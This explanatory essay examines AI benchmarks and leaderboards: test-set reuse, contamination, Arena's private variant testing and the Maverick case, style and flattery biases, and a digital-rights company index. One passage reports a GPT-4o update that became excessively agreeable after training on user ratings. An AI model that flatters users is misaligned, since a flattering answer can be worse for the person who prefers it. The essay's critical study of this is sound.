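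Some of the resulting records may be luck, because training a neural network involves randomness and the same method can score slightly differently each time. Trosten, in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, objects that papers typically report a score from a single training run, so readers can't tell a small improvement from chance. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, go further and argue that the tables of scores in computational linguistics papers are irrelevant to knowledge. That seems too strong, given what researchers settled with such a table in 1987.

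The computational linguists Kenneth Church and Valia Kordoni, who criticised state-of-the-art chasing in 2022, were more concerned that it displaces activities such as collaboration with other disciplines. They blamed poor reviewing and a lack of leadership, and feared that inflated claims of superhuman performance would lead to another collapse in funding.

Researchers also reuse a small number of datasets. Koch and colleagues took 26,691 papers from Papers With Code, a catalogue of machine-learning papers and results, and sorted them by task, such as face recognition or translation. They then calculated a Gini coefficient for each task, which is 0 if its papers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median was 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that coefficient if one dataset accounted for 68% of uses and the others for 8% each. After adjusting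 for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 since 2015, though by less in language research.

Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset uses. Researchers also used many datasets for tasks other than the ones they were designed for. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation, for example, tested their models on a dataset made for that task.

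Some concentration on shared datasets is necessary, because two methods can only be compared on the same test, and Koch and colleagues call a degree of it healthy. It becomes a problem when the shared dataset is flawed or suits the task badly. In face recognition, a third of dataset uses involved collections funded entirely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. The creators of one such collection later withdrew it during a controversy over privacy.

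Koch and Peterson's larger claim is that benchmarks helped turn AI research into a monoculture. They searched papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for five approaches to machine learning. Papers on deep learning, which uses large neural networks, multiplied after 2012. The number of papers on the other approaches stayed about level while the field grew quickly, so their share shrank. Google, Facebook and other companies reinforced the trend because they had the money, data and computers to build larger networks, which reliably scored better. An anonymous scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that building larger networks was the path of least resistance, because "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable.

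The publication counts show that the field narrowed, but not that benchmarks narrowed it too much. If one approach is better at most tasks, researchers ought to move to it. Koch and Peterson think it is impossible to say whether a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than free exploration, and they accept that this one brought the field closer to its original goal of general AI. Progress since 2024 has strengthened that last point.

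The narrowing did have drawbacks, however. Large networks use a lot of electricity, need vast amounts of data and are hard to explain, none of which shows up in a table of accuracy scores. In a 2020 critique of language leaderboards, Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky argued that a model that is expensive to run is worth less to the people who have to run it, but that its leaderboard ranking doesn't reflect this. This is the displacement that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, with effort moving to accuracy and away from efficiency and explanation, though the gains in accuracy can still be real.

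Researchers have disagreed about whether that trade was worthwhile. In a 2017 award speech at NeurIPS, a leading conference, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because its practitioners got results they couldn't explain. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied that rejecting effective methods because no theory covered them was like looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

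### Had years of reuse made the scores meaningless?

Standard statistical advice is to use a test set once. Suppose a hundred teams each try a thousand variations of a model and publish whichever scores best on the same 10,000 images. Some variations will win because they happen to suit those images, and later teams will build on them. The top score could then rise for years without models getting better at recognising new images.

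Recht and several colleagues tested this directly, first in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten categories that many researchers had used for almost a decade. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to ImageNet. The researchers rebuilt both test sets by taking new pictures from the original sources and following the original labelling instructions, then ran about a decade's worth of published models on the new pictures.

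Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. When an ImageNet answer was counted as correct if it was among the model's top five guesses, the best model's drop equalled about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the fall:

- **Adaptation.** Researchers had tuned their models to the old test images, so the old scores were too high.
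- **Difficulty.** The new images were harder in some systematic way, despite the effort to match them.
- **Chance.** The new sample happened to contain more hard images.

Chance could not explain the drop in accuracy, because a test of 10,000 images has a margin of error of only about one point. Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones to separate the effect of adaptation from that of difficulty. Newer models come from a longer history of tuning on the same images, so they should have lost the most accuracy if adaptation were to blame.

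The models that scored highest on the old tests lost the least accuracy on the new ones. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model that had scored 70% would get about 57.5% on the new images, and one that had scored 80% would get about 68.6%. A ten-point lead on the old test became a lead of about eleven points. On CIFAR-10, where researchers had done even more tuning, each point gained on the old test was worth about 1.7 points on the new one.

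The order of the models hardly changed either. The top ImageNet model fell to third, the fourth-ranked model rose to first, and AlexNet stayed 64th.

The difficulty of the new images explains the lower scores better than adaptation to the old ones, although a similar amount of adaptation in every model would also lower all the scores and leave the ranking unchanged. A method from before the deep learning boom lost 11.0 points on ImageNet, about as much as the 10.7 lost by the best model, even though it came before most of the tuning. Recht and colleagues could also bring scores almost exactly back to their old level by choosing only the easiest of the new images.

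These results mostly rule out gaming by image researchers. Years of competition on one test produced models that were better at recognising pictures no one had tuned them on. The results also show that a benchmark can rank models correctly but give a misleading measure of how good they are. A claim that a model matches human accuracy depends on how the test's builders chose the images. The new pictures also came from the same websites as the old ones, so the study doesn't show that the ranking would hold for other kinds of images, such as medical scans.

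Prize competitions on the data science website Kaggle provide a second test. During a contest, competitors see their scores on one part of the test data, but Kaggle picks the winner using another part that it keeps hidden. Rebecca Roelofs, Recht and others compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred competitions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the public scores as a remarkably good guide to the final order, even when thousands of teams entered one contest.

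*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of 15 years of the site, identifies exceptions in which public and private scores differed widely, and warns that competitors can easily overfit a public leaderboard by tuning to its particular data. These exceptions are compatible with the earlier finding, because a study that looks for the largest gaps will find some even if the gaps in most competitions are small.

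Scores can also leak the answers to a hidden test. A competitor who changes one answer and resubmits learns from the score whether the change was right. In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt analysed how such repeated submissions inflate scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract visual puzzles, acknowledged that their contest faced this risk. By 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

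Hardt has since written a book about this puzzle, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet that statisticians would have kept locked away. Benchmarks, in Hardt's words, "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems are still studying why the rankings stay reliable under such heavy use. Part of the reason may be that most researchers used the tests to check ideas they expected to work on pictures in general, rather than to extract the answers.

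### When the answers are in the training data

A language model can memorise test questions without its developers intending it, a problem researchers call contamination. ImageNet models learned from a fixed set of training images, separate from the test, but language models learn from a large part of the public internet, which includes many published benchmarks along with their answers.

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, collect evidence that some models have seen benchmark questions before being tested on them. Audits that searched for benchmark questions in other text found overlaps of more than 45% on some question-answering tests. Researchers also hid an answer option in questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to fill it in. GPT-4 succeeded 57% of the time, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the questions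 before.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and neither figure shows how much contamination raised any model's score, because a model may have seen a question that it could have answered anyway. Recht and colleagues' finding that ImageNet's rankings held up may not apply to language models. The models they studied had all trained on much the same images, whereas each AI company now chooses its own training text and rarely publishes it. If one model has seen far more of a test than another, their order could be wrong as well as their scores.

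Wohnig and colleagues also describe how the choice of questions can distort a comparison. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, kept only questions that five models had failed. A new model of the same ability would probably fail different questions, so it would score higher than those five without being any better. Developers also bias comparisons when they report only the tests on which their model did well.

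### Using leaderboards without trusting them

Researchers know about many of these problems. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, all students or postdoctoral researchers, about language model leaderboards. Seven recognised that companies could game fixed tests. Some still used the rankings to shortlist models, which they then tried themselves. Seven of the eight relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations when choosing a model.

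Pressure to match the state of the art depended on the field. All three researchers in natural language processing said reviewers expected a comparison with the best available model, and one complained of lacking the resources that a Google researcher has. Those who studied human–computer interaction or privacy felt no such pressure. Seven of the eight researchers wanted leaderboards to show what a model costs to use, an omission that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had criticised.

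Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that five of the eight had barely heard of leaderboards before the study, including one who had never checked a ranking. Their conclusion probably fits the language researchers best. The study can show that people use leaderboards they distrust, but it had too few participants, recruited largely through one Canadian university, to show how common this is.

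This suggests that rankings influence what researchers publish more than which tools they pick. Researchers can ignore the leaderboard and ask a friend when choosing a model, but they have to satisfy reviewers to publish a paper.

### Open problems as a benchmark

A test's answers can't leak if nobody has found them yet. In 2026 AI companies competed to solve famous open problems in mathematics, and solved several. No model can have memorised a proof that didn't exist, so these results are strong evidence that progress goes well beyond test scores.

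Many mathematicians still objected. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems but say the push to solve them "as a benchmark" harms mathematics. By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed. Three days before the declaration, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, notes that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video months earlier.

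The medallists' argument resembles Goodhart's law. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because people could rarely do it without inventing ideas that others then studied, simplified and taught. The signatories think a solution no longer brings the understanding that made the problem worth solving when AI companies rush to announce it without a proper write-up, an account of what is new in the method, or due credit to earlier work. This isn't gaming in the usual sense, since a correct proof still solves the problem.

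Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. But in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he rejects the idea that problems are only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians want understanding mainly so that they can solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong.

Others were less sympathetic, including the two respondents in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. Nguyen would consider it a discovery in itself if celebrated problems turned out to be easy for machines. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding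 matters most, but points out that universities have spent decades judging mathematicians by their lists of publications. Doğan finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

The declaration warns of harm that "could" happen, and nobody has yet measured whether mathematicians are learning less. Gowers's own experience suggests that part of the loss is avoidable. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with a case he didn't know Euler had settled two centuries before. He failed, but what he found along the way helped him understand later lessons much better. Mathematicians can still learn from working on a solved problem, but they can no longer earn a publication or a prize for solving it first. The damage will therefore depend a good deal on whether universities go on rewarding them mainly for being first.

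## How far can a chatbot's rank rise without a better chatbot?

A leaderboard based on users' votes avoids one weakness of fixed tests, because a model can't memorise answers to questions nobody has asked yet. The best known is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The computer scientists whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed had limited trust in any leaderboard, but they consistently preferred ones based on votes to fixed benchmarks.

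A visitor to Arena types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The site reveals their names after the visitor votes for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking.

Arena ranks chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, because counting wins alone would be unfair to a chatbot that happened to face strong opponents. The method gives each chatbot a strength, and assumes that A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Arena's software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can compare chatbots that have never been matched against each other. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time.

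Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400)).

If model A scores 1,450 on Arena and model B scores 1,400, A should win about 57% of the votes, leaving ties aside. With a 100-point lead, it should win about 64%. Voters therefore often prefer the lower-scoring model even when the other has a clear lead.

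### Testing many variants and publishing one

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these votes and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. They started the project after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to come up less often than its proprietary rivals.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. A developer could enter unreleased models under code names, see how each one scored, and publish only the one it liked best. The researchers collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, plus 16 more from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because models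 sometimes misidentify their developer.

Publishing only the best result inflates a score even if the variants are equally good. Each variant's measured score differs a little from its true score by chance, and the developer picks the luckiest. With ten equally good variants, the best score will on average lie 1.54 standard errors above the truth. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error, and it shrinks as votes accumulate. For a model facing well-measured opponents of about its own strength, it is roughly 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000. The expected inflation is then:

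| Equally good variants tested | Inflation in standard errors | Points after 1,000 votes each | Points after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

A small advantage in score can move a model up several places when other models have similar scores. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice without telling Arena, and it scored 1,069 under one code name and 1,052 under the other. Four other models ranked between the two copies. A model that gained 17 points by luck would be expected to win 52% of votes against an equally good rival, instead of 50%.

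The two scores were within each other's margins of error, as LMArena objected. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can choose between two scores benefits from this kind of error.

Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere had considered for release. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. A gap that size is less likely to be luck, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. In that case, private testing helped identify a model that Arena's users liked more, rather than one that got a lucky score.

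### Unequal data and unequal removals

Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that runs a model on its own servers sees the user's prompt each time the model appears in a battle. Singh and colleagues estimated from battle counts that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka.

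Past prompts are useful because people repeat them. About 7% of the prompts sent to Cohere's models in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To find out what a developer could gain from this, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

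| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score slipped slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. But someone who uses a chatbot for the kinds of questions people ask on Arena might well find the third copy better, and an exam of academic knowledge wouldn't show that.

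The experiment is also weak evidence of how far a model would rise on Arena itself, since no people voted in it. ArenaHard's rankings normally have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure is for models in general. The correlation could be weaker among models trained on Arena's prompts.

The remaining criticism was about how Arena removed models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models and 88% or 89% of open ones, a modest difference.

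Removing a model freezes its record while the questions keep changing. Non-English prompts rose from 24% of the total in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian but was removed early had little chance to benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated a ranking of four models and removed one halfway through, just as users moved from one kind of task to another. The order of the remaining three changed too. Removals can therefore distort a ranking, though the simulation doesn't measure how much they distorted Arena's.

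### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta tested 27 variants before it released the Llama 4 models in April 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes this testing in its conference abstract without naming Meta, and reports that the developer then published one variant, which took second place. That entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the Maverick that people could download.

After users questioned the result, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so people could judge the answers themselves, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to change its rules.

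Maverick is the clearest example of a misleading rank on Arena, and the case doesn't depend on any statistical argument. The votes may have been perfectly accurate about the experimental model, but they were no guide to the one Meta released. A developer or business that chose Maverick because of its rank would have got a different model from the one people had voted on.

### Arena's reply and its new rules

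LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of the study. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. LMArena said open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not the 8.8% it attributed to the study. Singh and colleagues' figure of about 9% covered only fully open-source models. With open-weight models included, their total is 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

LMArena also denied having a secret policy on private testing. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the leaderboard, had announced in March 2024 that developers could test unreleased models anonymously. But LMArena promised in its reply to state "explicitly" that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later stated this. The company said every developer had the same right, and that it had tested nine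 unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives two inconsistent estimates, about 100 points for ten variants and about 50 points for twenty. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's reply, objects that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary, and that the simulation did not separate finding a better variant from finding a lucky one. In LMArena's own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the first table.

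LMArena is probably right about luck, then. Choosing among equally good variants can't raise a score by 100 points with that many votes, and new votes shrink the advantage. If a model gains 17 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes and then receives 2,000 more, about 6 points remain if Arena counts all the votes, and none if it counts only the new ones. LMArena also argued that benchmarks should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable as long as the model voters like best is also the best one, which is harder to establish.

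Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It had originally planned to do this only for developers that tested more than ten variants at once. A developer that wants a public score before release must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version is different. This rule addresses what happened with Maverick. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

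Developers can still test many variants privately and leave the weaker scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal, so readers can't tell whether a new entry was a developer's only attempt or the best of thirty.

### Length, formatting and flattery

Voters can prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with its content. A longer answer looks more thorough, and headings and bullet points make an answer look better organised. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which adjusts for an answer's length and how many headings, bold phrases and list items it has.

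Style control adds features of style, such as length, to the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes longer ones and wins 55% of the votes for that reason. The ordinary formula would rate that model 35 points higher. With style control, the formula also uses all the battles to estimate how much voters in general favor longer answers. It then attributes the 35 points to length and rates the two models equally.

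Adjusting a chatbot's rank for the length of its answers may take away credit it deserved when an answer is longer because it includes a step that the other model left out. The correction also covers only features that software can count, such as length and headings, so a chatbot can still win votes with a warm tone or a confident manner.

Flattery is the most worrying of these, because a flattering answer may be worse for the person who prefers it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable, and partly blamed training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode shows that training on users' approval can encourage flattery, but those ratings didn't come from Arena, so it isn't evidence of how many Arena votes flattery wins. Style control doesn't measure flattery either.

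Arena can also correct only the biases it knows about. In 2026 it began turning a tenth of ordinary chats into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the votes from these chats revealed two more biases. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model they had already been talking to. Arena added both biases to its formula in May.

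### How stable the rankings are

Arena's top models are often so close that a few votes decide their order. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the smallest change to a public set of 57,477 Arena votes that would put a different model first. Removing five carefully chosen votes was enough. Removing votes at random hardly affected the overall order, so the five-vote result measures how the ranking holds up against the worst possible change rather than ordinary noise.

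It also happens outside chatbot rankings. Removing 24 of nearly 110,000 basketball results changed the top team. When two competitors are almost level, any method that always picks a winner will depend on a few results. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake the higher one by more than the margin of error, and this took about 13 times as many changes on average. Readers who treat models with overlapping margins as tied are therefore much less likely to be misled than those who look only at first place.

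Dishonest developers could also manipulate the rankings deliberately. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated this using more than 100,000 public Arena votes and found that any one of several strategies could raise some models by 15 places or more. They trace the weakness to the Bradley–Terry model, which behaves much like the Borda count, an election rule under which a candidate's position can depend on which other candidates are standing. Leaderboards run in good faith therefore have the same weakness. Fleisig and colleagues also propose a defence against each strategy they studied.

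The largest effects in the simulations required changing or adding votes equal to about a tenth of the dataset. Interference on that scale would be much harder on the live site, because Arena has now collected more than 10 million votes, screens for bots and limits how often people can vote. The simulations show that this kind of interference can change rankings, but they are not evidence that any company has done it.

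### When pleasing voters is gaming

A developer that trains its model to win votes may be giving people what they want. If users find short paragraphs easier to read, a model that writes them has improved for those users, and its higher score is accurate. But publishing a lucky variant is gaming, because that variant is no better than the ones the developer discarded. Winning a high score with a model that the public never receives is also gaming.

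Tuning a released model to voters' tastes is harder to classify, because the classification depends on what people take the score to mean. Arena describes its rankings as grounded in "community judgment", and by that standard a model that more people prefer is better. But a company choosing a model to summarise contracts may read the same ranking as a guide to accuracy, which voters often can't check in the time they spend on an answer.

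Arena's voters also differ from AI users in general. Singh and colleagues note that the voters lean towards software developers. In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

Arena has started to supplement votes with evidence of what users do. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with several steps. The leaderboard draws on signals such as whether people download the files an agent makes or ask it to try again. These signals are harder to influence with charm than votes are, but they can also mislead. One originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, which gave models that made more mistakes more chances to score and gave no credit for getting things right the first time. Arena changed that measure in September and added a separate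 table of agents' safety in October.

### Who pays for Arena

Arena became a company in April 2025. Since September 2025 it has sold detailed analyses of how models perform with its users to businesses, including the developers it ranks. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that these sales were running at $100 million a year by June 2026, up from $30 million in December. Customers pay for what they use, so the income could fall quickly if a few large developers left.

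In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round. Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla in OpenAI, so some of Arena's owners have a financial interest in companies near the top of its rankings.

The World Bank was in a similar position when it sold advice to governments that it also ranked. Arena has some protection that the Bank lacked, because Arena's customers compete with each other and favouring one would anger the rest. Arena has also published some of the votes and the code that computes its rankings, though outsiders can't recompute every score without the full data.

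The more immediate concern is that developers who pay for detailed results learn what Arena's voters like and can train their next models to match, without anyone breaking a rule or altering a score. In 2025 Singh and colleagues objected that large developers were getting most of this information free. A university lab that can't afford Arena's service is still at a disadvantage.

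## Have indices changed technology companies' policies?

Raters have graded AI developers on safety for only a few years, a short time to see policies change, but internet and telecommunications companies have a longer record. Ranking Digital Rights, a nonprofit research group that Rebecca MacKinnon founded in 2013, has scored them on privacy and freedom of expression since 2015. MacKinnon had argued in her book *Consent of the Networked* that people should defend their rights against companies as firmly as they do against governments.

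The World Economic Forum's *Ranking Digital Rights* lists the group as part of New America, a Washington think tank. In 2024 the group moved to another rater of companies, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights*, and it is now independent. *The politics of internet freedom rankings* (Lokot and Wijermars, 2023) lists corporate money among its funding sources, but Ranking Digital Rights says it receives none.

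### What the index scores

The 2022 edition of Ranking Digital Rights' index for large internet platforms scored 14 companies on 58 indicators, each combining up to 12 narrower questions. Ranking Digital Rights' *Using Data to Support Social Movements*, by Temple University researcher Lauren Kogen, gives the example of whether a company discloses that it shares users' information with governments. A company that admits handing over data can earn credit here, while one that hands over nothing but never mentions the subject can't.

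The scores rely entirely on what companies publish. Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Theory of Change* leaves it to other researchers to test whether companies follow their stated policies.

Before publication, each company sees its preliminary results and can comment on them. Gutermuth (2018), a member of the project, explains in *Ranking Digital Rights* that this helps companies spot policies they could easily disclose or improve. Private assurances don't count, so a company that thinks its score is too low has to publish information to raise it.

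This gives companies a reason to be more open, but they may respond only by producing a document. Ranking Digital Rights developed the index with Sustainalytics, an ESG rater. Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that Sustainalytics' scores rose within a month of a change in weights.

### Most companies improve, usually by a little

Most companies have improved in each of these comparisons:

| Period | Companies compared | Companies that improved |
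|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2018 | 22 | 17 |
| 2018 to 2019 | 22 | 19 |
| 2022 to 2025, internet platforms | 13 | 10 |
| 2022 to 2026, telecommunications | 12 | 9 |

These totals leave out companies without an earlier score. The 2019 edition, for instance, covered 24 companies, but only 22 had appeared before. Sources also disagree about how many companies the first edition covered in 2015. The World Economic Forum and Ranking Digital Rights count 16, while Lokot and Wijermars count eight.

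The share of companies that improved has stayed at three-quarters or more, but it doesn't show how much they improved. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) shows that Baidu gained 4.4 points out of 100, while Amazon, Yandex, Kakao and Meta gained about one point each. Microsoft must be among the ten that improved, since only X, VK and Apple fell, yet its score was 50% in both editions. Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025) calls the same results stagnation, and no company scored above 50%. It reports two declines rather than three, probably because rounding hides Apple's 0.27-point fall.

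The first two rows of the table look better, but a new law may partly explain them. The 2018 edition came out in April, a month before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Two of the improvements Gutermuth highlights, in how companies respond to data breaches and how users can control their information, fall under the regulation. MacKinnon, who was well placed to know but also had a stake in the answer, told DW Akademie that many of the changes responded directly to the previous year's evaluation.

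The regulation is a poorer explanation for companies' disclosures about the posts and accounts they removed. None of the ranked companies published data on these removals in 2015, but four did by the 2018 edition. The index may have encouraged them, but so may politicians, who were pressing social media companies about content at the time.

Ranking Digital Rights attributes the largest gains after 2022 mainly to causes other than its own index, namely a three-year regulatory crackdown in China and pressure from international investors. Alibaba improved most, and Baidu and Tencent also made notable progress.

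The case of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also casts doubt on how much the index changed companies' policies. The index first scored ByteDance in 2025, placing it near the middle overall and above every other company on freedom of expression. ByteDance had therefore become about as open as companies that the index had scored for years. The index may still have influenced it somewhat, because ByteDance could have studied the published criteria, and the American LGBTQ organisation GLAAD had already scored TikTok with a method adapted from them. But ByteDance was also under heavy political pressure in the United States.

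X, formerly Twitter, had long held first place in the index, but by 2025 it had lost 14.6 points and dropped to seventh, the largest fall in the index's history. After Elon Musk bought the company and took it private, X stopped describing how its leaders oversaw human rights and suspended its transparency reports. It published a new report in September 2024, a month after the cut-off for the 2025 edition, so a later cut-off would probably have made the fall smaller. Still, holding first place was not enough to make Musk keep the old disclosures going.

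### What companies and campaigners told evaluators

Interviews with company staff can help explain why a policy changed, which scores can't do. Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Impact* cites an independent evaluator who interviewed 12 company representatives in the summer of 2018. Eight confirmed their companies had made changes to fit the indicators better.

The evaluator was almost certainly Kogen, who evaluated the index that year. In her own account, she mentions interviews with 14 civil society organisations. The two figures cover different groups of people, so they don't conflict.

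The eight confirmations are better evidence of influence than the 17 higher scores, but they came from people who had agreed to talk to the evaluator, and companies that ignored the index were probably less likely to agree. Representatives of four companies outside the index also said that it had influenced them or that they would probably use it within three years, so that count combines reported influence with possible future use.

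Some companies have publicly credited the Ranking Digital Rights index. MTN, a South African telecommunications company, published its first transparency report and cited Ranking Digital Rights as a key source of reporting standards. Telefónica carried out all three recommendations in its 2019 report card, and a Telefónica director is quoted as saying that the index "helps us a lot in improving our policies and management systems".

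Being scored can also make a company less willing to talk. Roya Pakzad, whose organisation Taraaz helped apply the method to messaging apps in Iran, told Ranking Digital Rights that the companies in the study completely ignored the researchers. Companies outside the study were interested in using the accompanying workbook to update their policies. Pakzad thought these companies felt safe because nobody had scored them.

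Kogen's published analysis deals mainly with campaigners. Kogen (2022), in *From Statistics to Stories*, argues that an index can give them three things:

- legitimate information, because journalists often see campaigners as biased and trust a careful index more;
- newsworthy information, because news organisations want evidence of misconduct but have less money to look for it;
- flexible information, because groups with different aims can pick out the indicators that support their own stories.

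On this account, an index puts pressure on companies partly through campaigners who turn its figures into news. Kogen found that many campaigners struggled to do this. Each edition produces tens of thousands of data points, and small organisations with overworked staff often didn't know where to start. Many wanted Ranking Digital Rights to sort the data for them.

The campaign group Access Now used the index's results to write to all 24 ranked companies in October 2019, according to *Stepping up to the challenge* (Oribhabor, 2020). Interviews and letters like these show that people use the index, but they are much weaker evidence that companies treat anyone differently as a result.

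### Shareholders and the Apple claim

Investors can press a company more formally, by putting resolutions to a vote at its annual meeting. In an interview with Ranking Digital Rights for its tenth anniversary, MacKinnon said one of her proudest moments at the organisation was seeing Apple "actually making changes in response to the shareholder resolution that cited our data".

This is the founder's account, and she doesn't name the changes or the resolution. The most likely candidate is Apple's formal commitment to human rights, which Ranking Digital Rights lists among the milestones of its 2020 index. The group also says a shareholder resolution first cited it in 2020, so the dates match.

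Even if Apple responded to the resolution, the index may have contributed little. Investors might have filed the same resolution without the data, and Apple might have given way because of the votes or the publicity. A statement from Apple, or from the investors who negotiated with it, would be much better evidence. The change was also probably a written commitment, which doesn't show how Apple handles government demands to remove apps.

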